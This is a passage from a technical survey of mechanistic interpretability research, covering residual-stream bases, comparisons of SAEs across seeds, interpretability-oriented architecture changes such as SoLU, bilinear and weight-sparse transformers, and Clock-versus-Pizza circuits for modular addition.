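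Tokens with similar activations should also have similar sign patterns on the axes of almost any rotated basis. If two vectors are at an angle $\theta$, a randomly chosen axis gives both the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/180°$. Vectors 60° apart agree in sign on about 600 of 900 random axes, and vectors at right angles agree on about 450. If the signs were independent across axes, these counts would typically vary by only about 15, so counting matching signs would easily separate the two cases.

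Nalagatla also found that a trained classifier's weights nearly always had the same signs as the sign patterns. This agreement is likely in any basis, because a linear classifier has one weight per axis whichever axes we choose. The most direct test would be to rotate the stream at random and see whether individual axes separate the categories less well. Nalagatla claims only that the raw channels are good enough for reading features, not that they are the only basis or the best one.

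### Are separately trained models rotated copies?

If training made particular channels stand for particular features, two models trained from different seeds should have matching channels, perhaps in a different order. The models might instead contain the same features in unrelated directions if training didn't favour the channel axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues for this second possibility. It claims that separately trained transformers compute the same function, with residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation.

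McCann tested this in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets of three types, and in nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. To compare two seeds, McCann ran both on the same text and calculated the rotation that brought one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F,$$

where each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ holds one seed's activations for the same token, with the mean removed. The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

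McCann then applied an SAE trained on one seed's activations to another seed's activations, with and without this rotation. The table gives the range across different points in the Pythia models. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the mean.

| Measure across Pythia-70m seeds | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the SAE's reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
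| Average correlation of each latent's firing | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The large improvement in reconstruction is weak evidence for shared features. In the bracket model, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contains no sparse features, but the SAE still explained 0.94 to 0.98 of its variance, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the other seeds' activations after rotation. Much of the recovery could therefore come from matching the overall spread of the activations. Comparing when individual latents fire is a better test, and on Pythia most latents still fired quite differently in the two seeds.

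McCann reports another result that is hard to reconcile with random rotation. Separate SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds learned dictionaries whose directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. McCann explains this by saying that the dictionary directions align while the SAE's encoder reads from a rotated frame. But the dictionary directions lie in the same stream that the encoder reads. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, a direction's best match among 4,096 others should have a similarity below 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed them little during training, which used at most about 65,000 activation vectors.

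The seeds' weights are not rotated copies of each other either. McCann searched for the rotations, neuron rescalings and reorderings of heads and neurons that best aligned the weights of two bracket models. After alignment, the mean squared difference in the worst-matching matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance. The effects of removing individual components were only partly correlated between seeds, at 0.52 to 0.69. McCann also applied steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change a model's behaviour, to other seeds, but did not rotate them first. These experiments therefore don't show that the rotation carries a feature's causal effects from one seed to another.

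McCann's evidence that the rotation is random comes from two measurements of $R$ itself. One is its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every channel in place. For any rotation,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. In a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so for Pythia's 512 channels the distance is about $\sqrt{1024} = 32.00$. McCann measured 31.99 on average. But a random reordering of the channels would give almost the same number. On average it leaves one channel in place, so the sum is 1 and the distance is about $\sqrt{1022} = 31.97$.

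The second measurement uses the eigenvalues of $R$, which lie on the unit circle in the complex plane. McCann found them spread around the circle as they would be for a random rotation. Again, a random reordering of the channels looks similar, because most channels belong to large rings in which each channel moves to the next one's place, and a ring of $L$ channels produces $L$ evenly spaced eigenvalues. Neither measurement can distinguish models with unrelated axes from models with matching channels in a different order.

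A third measurement tests whether the channels match. McCann found the reordering of channels closest to each fitted rotation, and the distance between the two averaged 29.6. An exact match would have given zero. At 29.6, the average overlap between a channel and its partner was only about 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. A completely random rotation would be about 30 from its closest reordering, because there are so many to choose from. Most channels in one Pythia seed therefore have no counterpart in another.

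This check weights all channels equally, so it could easily miss a few outlier channels of the kind Adam produces. If ten such channels matched perfectly and the rest were random, the distance would fall by only about 0.3. The data also hardly constrain the fitted rotation in directions where the activations barely vary, so it may look random there.

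## Do changed architectures reveal structure or create it?

Researchers have little to guide them in choosing a basis for an ordinary transformer layer. They can rotate its residual stream without changing what the network computes, and many of its MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers have therefore redesigned the layer so that its built-in units are easier to interpret.

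When a redesigned layer has readable units, the redesign may have revealed features that an ordinary layer also holds, in directions that are harder to read. It may instead have created the units by leading the network to learn features that an ordinary layer doesn't have. To tell which is right, researchers have to check whether a finding also holds in an ordinary model, and few have tried.

### Neurons that compete

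Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's activation function with one that makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The softmax divides a fixed total among the neurons, and neurons with large inputs get most of it. An input of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ comes out almost unchanged, whereas $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ comes out as $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. A feature that uses one neuron keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. This gives training a reason to line features up with neurons.

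The new activation function made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation directly after the function restored the lost performance. In tests from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the redesigned models performed like ordinary models whose size differed from theirs by no more than 5%.

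Annotators measured readability by looking at the passages where each neuron fired most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance with 60 neurons from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the old activation function scored about halfway between the original and changed models, so part of the gain probably came from the normalisation.

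The extra normalisation also lets the network recover features spread across several neurons, which SoLU shrinks. Suppose one input sets four neurons to $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ and another sets them to $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. SoLU turns these into about $(1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)$ and $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both into $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The annotators saw the activations before normalisation, where the second pattern is easy to miss, but the rest of the network receives it as strongly as the first.

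Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and one of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand. Weak activations had far more unrelated causes after the normalisation than before it, though the check was informal and not blinded. The team suspected that the model has some features aligned with neurons and many others hidden in small activations, where they are arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model.

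The researchers also saw circumstantial evidence for superposition in the model's performance, which fell when features couldn't easily share neurons and recovered when they could. If they were right, the redesign rearranged features more than it removed them. But nobody matched the readable neurons to features of the ordinary models, so the experiment can't show whether the two kinds of model have the same features. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because a neuron that responds most strongly to one theme may respond weakly to many others.

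### A loss that favours mixed neurons

Another approach is to force neurons to fire rarely. Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons still mixed features. The researchers explained this using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't.

Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next token. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty. On the other three quarters of inputs, it has to split its prediction among three tokens, with a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the average loss is about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token down to two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training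 therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B.

The preference depends on the loss. If training instead minimised the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, both versions of the neuron would have an average error of exactly 0.5, and training would favour neither. The data contain the same four features under both losses, so what a neuron stands for depends partly on the loss. An SAE, which trains on squared error, avoids this particular incentive to mix features.

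Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning, and they turned to SAEs. Their argument is strongest for layers with fewer neurons than features. If the toy model had four neurons, each could represent one feature and the loss would fall to zero. An ordinary language model probably has far more features than neurons, but a redesign that makes very wide layers practical might reduce the pressure to mix features within neurons.

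### Neurons that multiply

In a ReLU layer, a neuron's effect depends on whether its input is above zero, so researchers can't work out the layer's behaviour from the weights alone without considering which neurons are on. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer without this switching. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

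$$n_a = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x).$$

The layer's output along any chosen direction is then $x^\top Q x$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$, which comes directly from the weights. Any such matrix splits into eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so that

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2.$$

This is an exact description of the layer for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

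For example, suppose $p$ is 1 after a negation such as "not", and $q$ is 1 when the context suggests that a negative word like "bad" comes next. A neuron that computes $pq$ responds only when both are present. Split into eigenvectors, it becomes

$$pq = \tfrac14 (p+q)^2 - \tfrac14 (p-q)^2.$$

If only one of the two is present, each term is $\tfrac14$, so they cancel. If both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

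Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories. It computes a feature that promotes words like "good" when a negation appears in a context that favours words like "bad". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. An approximation using only those two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The researchers chose this circuit by hand, but two eigenvectors were also enough to approximate most other features well when those features were active.

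The formula for $pq$ also shows that, without the switching, a layer's function doesn't determine which neurons it has. One neuron that multiplies $p$ by $q$ can be replaced by two neurons that compute the squares of $p + q$ and $p - q$, without changing the function. ReLU neurons don't allow such a swap, as we saw earlier. The eigenvectors don't identify a true set of features either, because they depend on which output direction the researcher chooses and must be at right angles even if the network's features are not.

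In a shallow image classifier, the output directions are the classes. Pearce and colleagues trained several classifiers on handwritten digits, and the leading eigenvectors for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. For the language models, they took the input and output features from sparse autoencoders. The weights then show exactly how the input features combine, but the features still depend on the autoencoders.

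According to Pearce and colleagues, bilinear layers predict text better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU, the design common in current models. It is less clear what they reveal about other architectures. In one test, the researchers took up a public challenge to work out the rule that an image classifier had learned. The rule was to accept images that resemble a hidden target image or its negative. Their method could not analyse the original classifier, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task, and its largest eigenvector was a picture of the target. They could recover the rule this way because both networks had learned the same task, even if the networks had different internal units.

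### Removing layer normalisation

A researcher can also start from an ordinary model and remove something, such as layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$ each time a component reads it. If a head adds 3 to a channel, the next component reads $3/\sigma$. If another head doubles $\sigma$ by writing to other channels, the next component reads only half as much. So nobody can trace the first head's effect exactly without knowing what every other component has written.

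Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in every layer of GPT-2 Small. Doing this all at once broke the model beyond repair. When he replaced $\sigma$ in one normalisation step at a time and continued training in between, the model recovered after each change. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

The final model, without normalisation, had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The original GPT-2 had a loss of 3.095 on the same text, but it lacked the extra training that had adapted the final model to this kind of text. A matched control, which received the same training but kept its normalisation, had a lower loss of 2.966. On a second collection of text the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

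*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, again with matched controls. Longer training did not close the gap with the controls, so normalisation seems to give a small benefit that models without it cannot fully replace.

This redesign stays closer to an ordinary model than the others do, because most of the training happened before the change. Even so, Heimersheim doesn't know whether a circuit found in the altered model would also be in the original. The original stopped working when he fixed every $\sigma$, so the later training must have changed how its parts work together. Comparing the two models' features would show how much.

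Removing normalisation makes a model's paths easier to follow, but it doesn't help researchers choose a basis. As we saw earlier, when a stream has no normalisation, we can stretch it as well as rotate it, so researchers have even less reason to prefer one set of axes than they do in an ordinary layer.

### When worse models look more readable

A redesign can also make a model seem more readable by damaging it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports an example found while training eight models with GPT-2 Small's architecture, each with a different seed. Five trained normally and reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7 (lower is better). The other three ended between 21.6 and 39.5.

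Oskin scored how well a neuron's weights reveal which inputs drive it. The three bad models scored higher (40.7 to 49.2) than the five good ones (33.6 to 38.4). The early layers of the bad models also used fewer independent directions, so there was less to interpret. If the bad models had come from a new architecture, comparing readability alone would have made that architecture look better.

Oskin also trained variants that differed only in the MLP's activation function. With smooth functions that always increase, such as the sigmoid, the weights revealed a neuron's inputs much more fully than with GELU, the usual choice, which falls before it rises. Sigmoid-like neurons are harder to edit because they never switch off completely, so a new association added to one affects every token unless a second edit cancels it elsewhere.

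### Training most weights to be zero

In the most thorough redesign so far, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each optimiser update, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, though a weight could return from zero if later updates made it large enough. The fraction they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At many points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

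Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few residual channels, so spreading a feature over many channels takes many neurons. A researcher can also widen the model without adding non-zero weights. This answers part of the objection from the one-neuron example, since a wider layer can represent more features without mixing them.

The training rule makes the residual channels a privileged basis, which they are not in an ordinary transformer's formulas. Take a matrix that writes to a stream of two channels through a single non-zero weight, and apply the rotation $R$ from the earlier example:

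$$R W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ -1.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated matrix needs two non-zero weights to compute the same thing. A rule that allows only one would delete the 1.2 and change what the network computes. The redesign therefore creates a basis that is "true" in the first sense, but this doesn't show whether the features along the new axes also exist in ordinary models.

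Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could perform it. They fixed every other neuron or channel at its average activation over the training text, and required the remaining circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

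Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on the training data. Since the losses matched, the sparse model's circuits weren't smaller just because it had learned less. The circuits were also necessary, since fixing only their own units at their average values severely damaged performance.

The comparison also favours the sparse model because the researchers counted both circuits in the networks' own neurons and channels. Ordinary training does little to align a model's features with its channels, so an ordinary model's circuits might look much smaller along other axes. The result shows that sparse training puts small circuits along the built-in axes, but not that an ordinary model's computation is 16 times more complicated.

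### Two circuits in detail

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and worked through their circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings works in two steps and has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where the network reads or writes a residual channel.

The first MLP contains two neurons that respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects the presence of a quote. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so its sign shows the type.

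A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type forward. The model then predicts a double quote if the value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked what the units do on ordinary training text as well as on the task. On ordinary text, some units across their circuits still responded to just one thing, but others did not.

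Another circuit closes a list with two brackets if the list is nested inside another, and with one if it isn't. In its simplest form, the circuit has seven nodes and four connections. An attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends equally to all earlier tokens, so the head outputs the detector's average over the text so far. The model stores this average in a single residual channel as a measure of depth. A second head then triggers two closing brackets if the depth exceeds a threshold.

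An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the detector gives 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.075. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list runs on to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model classifies it as flat. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the flat list causes the opposite error by raising the average to 0.10.

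Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. The long lists caused errors in the full network as well as in the isolated circuit, and the full network's errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. This is strong evidence that the sparse model uses that channel to count, since the researchers had found the circuit with ordinary examples of the task.

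The bracket circuit is less tidy than it first appears. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They note that this can hide superposition, but they checked and found that it probably did no harm here.

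Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as the best ordinary ones. More complex tasks still produced features spread over several units. The researchers don't know whether wider models would fix this or whether a little superposition is always worthwhile.

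### What single weights do

Those circuits cover only a few chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked whether individual non-zero weights have a describable role across all of a model's text. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each predicting the tokens at which the weight matters. In one sparse model trained on simple stories, a weight mattered mainly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

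To test a guess, they put the weight back only at the tokens the guess picked out. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, while putting it back at all the other tokens could undo at most 25%. A guess also failed if it covered more than half of all tokens, because a guess of "every token" would otherwise pass. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights with a successful description. The strict test required the description to succeed reliably on average across ten further samples of text.

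| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the apparent successes in the ordinary models disappear under the strict test. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, and there the sparse model does about six times better. Its strict figure of 9.6% is below the 12 to 31% range cited earlier from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary, and the other sparse model's 15.0% is near the bottom of that range.

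Weights whose removal had a larger effect on the loss were easier to describe. Among non-zero weights with a large effect, 20 to 30% had a successful description in the sparse models, compared with 0 to 3% in the ordinary ones. But the ordinary models had very few such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70M contained none, so the 0 to 3% figure is based on little data.

Ordinary models do worse because we can rotate their residual streams freely, so a single weight has little fixed meaning. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by learning new components from the weights, while sparse training makes the weights themselves usable units. The successful descriptions therefore apply to sparse models, and they cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

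### Carrying the findings back

Gao and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that sparse and ordinary models work alike, one of which is behavioural. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. The two kinds of model also tend to have high losses on the same tokens, and their losses were about as strongly correlated as those of two ordinary models with different seeds.

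The attack's success on both models is reasonable evidence that they count brackets in a similar way, although other methods of counting might also fail on lists longer than most of those in the training text. It is almost no evidence of which units the ordinary model uses. Even if that model does take an average, it could store the result along any direction in its stream.

The other evidence comes from inside the networks. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model and connected them with "bridges." At every attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates the ordinary model's residual stream into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also includes hybrid runs, in which one model processes the early layers and the other finishes, and rewards them for matching the ordinary model's predictions.

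A bridge lets researchers change one channel in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the ordinary one. In the first test, they gave the ordinary model a string that opened with a double quote, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. When the bridge translated this change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". The ordinary model became more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker.

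These tests show that certain directions in the ordinary model affect its output as their labels predict, which is part of what the third sense of "true" requires. But any model that closes strings correctly has to carry the quote type forward somehow, so we should expect some direction to have this effect. A separate quote detector that determines where an attention head attends, like the one in the sparse model, would be more surprising, but changing the quote type alone can't show that the ordinary model has one.

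The bridges also influence what researchers find with them. Each bridge works much like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's channels, and training it pushes the sparse model to represent whatever helps it stand in for the ordinary model. Another sparse model, trained with a different seed or number of non-zero weights, might divide the same activations differently and still pass the same two tests. Gao and colleagues describe the bridge results as preliminary. So far, the results support the idea that ordinary models contain some of the same information in a form that researchers can edit, while the division into single channels comes from the sparse model's training.

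## Do the same circuits appear when the architecture changes?

Gao and colleagues' bridges linked sparse and ordinary models trained on code, where nobody knows the full solution in advance. For some small tasks, researchers can work out possible solutions mathematically, then check whether networks with different architectures use the same steps. The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 5$, for example, $3 + 4$ gives 2.

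### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The model reads "a b =" and has to output the sum. It first memorised the training set, which was 30% of the possible pairs. It answered most of the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

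The trained model places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the angle between neighbouring numbers is $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the embedding stores $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The attention layer and the MLP combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into a point for their sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

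The last matrices take the dot product of this point with the point for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The model adds these cosines over several frequencies to get the logit of $c$, the score that the softmax turns into a probability.

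To add 3 and 4 modulo 5 with $k = 1$, we put neighbouring numbers 72° apart. This places 3 at 216°, the point $(-0.81, -0.59)$, and 4 at 288°, the point $(0.31, -0.95)$. The two identities give $(-0.81, 0.59)$, the point at 144°, which represents 2. The table shows the resulting logits and those for $k = 2$.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
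| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.69 with one frequency to 2.5 with both, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other.

Nanda and colleagues' model used five frequencies. The matrix mapping its 512 neurons to the 113 logits had almost exactly ten independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only the part of the MLP's activations along those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed that part instead, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

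The cosine and sine axes themselves are only a convenient choice. Suppose we turn the point for the sum $s = a + b$ and the points for all the answers by the same angle $\varphi$. The logit is then

$$\cos(ws + \varphi)\cos(wc + \varphi) + \sin(ws + \varphi)\sin(wc + \varphi) = \cos\big(w(s-c)\big),$$

and $\varphi$ has dropped out. The task therefore fixes a plane for each frequency but no axes within it. Neither axis is enough alone, since the cosine has the same value, 0.31, for 1 and 4 in the example. These planes don't fit the assumption, common in dictionary learning, that every feature is a single direction with a single strength.

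### The same method with different frequencies

When $p$ is prime, the right answer scores highest at every frequency, so the task doesn't determine which frequencies a network should use. For $p = 113$ there are 56 different circles, since frequencies $k$ and $113 - k$ give the same circle, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) checked whether networks at least use the same method. They trained MLPs and one-layer transformers on seven tasks, each with four seeds. Two were modular addition, and the others involved combining permutations or the symmetries of a polygon. They generalised the circle method by assigning a matrix to each input, so that multiplying the matrices for two inputs gives the matrix for the answer. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of the planes above.

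Chughtai and colleagues found this method in both architectures and on all seven tasks, but the particular matrices varied with the seed. Transformers learned fewer of these matrices than MLPs, despite having more parameters. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Strong universality would mean that all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

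Even the weak version may be too strong for permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that later researchers took apart permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method. Chughtai and colleagues' account had explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings and passed their ablation tests, so other researchers can later reject an explanation that has this kind of evidence.

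### The Clock and the Pizza

In modular addition, the dispute is about what happens when researchers change the attention layer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and replaced the table of attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the model has ordinary attention. At $\alpha = 0$ attention no longer depends on the input, so it can only add up what it reads.

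Zhong and colleagues call the method described above the Clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, and ordinary attention can help because its weights depend on the input. Their model with constant attention did something else, which they call the Pizza. It starts from the average of the two points,

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

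which lies inside the circle and points at half the required angle, or directly away from it. The MLP then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The logit comes out as approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The first factor shrinks the Pizza's logit for the right answer when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. Modulo 5, the sums $1+1$, $3+4$ and $0+2$ all give 2. With frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 in every case, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. With frequency 2, the Pizza's values are 1, 0.31 and 0.81. A Pizza network benefits from using several frequencies because pairs that are far apart on one circle can be close together on another.

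Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. They measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, and divided that by its variation over all pairs. This ratio is low for a Pizza and high for a Clock. It was 0.17 for their model with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

The second measure compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A Pizza first adds the embeddings, so it should respond to both in the same way, whereas in a Clock the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

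Low values of $\alpha$ mostly produced Pizzas and high values mostly produced Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider models needed a higher $\alpha$ to become Clocks. So two networks that both answer every question correctly could seem to use different methods because of one setting in the attention layer.

These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did so. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left the question of how those networks work for later research.

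### Did any network learn the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of attention produce different circuits. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied what each group receives before the ReLU. A typical neuron in the first MLP layer receives

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R),$$

where the angles $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$ depend on the neuron. If the two angles are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs lie on a flat disc, the same disc that contains the Pizza's averages. If the angles are unrelated, the inputs need four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records the positions of $a$ and $b$ separately. Neither shape is the single circle that a Clock would have after attention.

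The researchers downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock and found the disc there too. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group of neurons they examined. They then compared 703 networks of four designs, and the angles had almost the same distribution with ordinary attention as with constant attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

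Part of this agreement follows from the designs. One of the four is an MLP that receives only the sum of the two embeddings. The sum doesn't show which part came from $a$, so the MLP's two angles have to be equal. Ordinary attention could have treated the two inputs differently, so finding the disc there is stronger evidence. But the disc alone doesn't explain why the two published networks scored so differently on both of Zhong's measures.

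The shape did change in one design, where an MLP received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together and learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. But a linear map can't turn the disc back into the torus, because the information about which number was which has been lost.

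McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks more broadly, by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

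This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Under its formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In the trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

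A broader description fits more networks. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly points out that, in modular addition, many possible circuits can implement one algorithm. Two networks that use the same algorithm may therefore have different circuits.

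### Learning a rule without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) made larger changes to the transformer. Their models had to infer a rule from one example and apply it to new tokens. In "cat dog dog sun map", the example "cat dog dog" follows the pattern ABB, so the next token is "map". If the example is "cat dog cat", the pattern is ABA and the next token is "sun". The tokens were arbitrary and changed from prompt to prompt.

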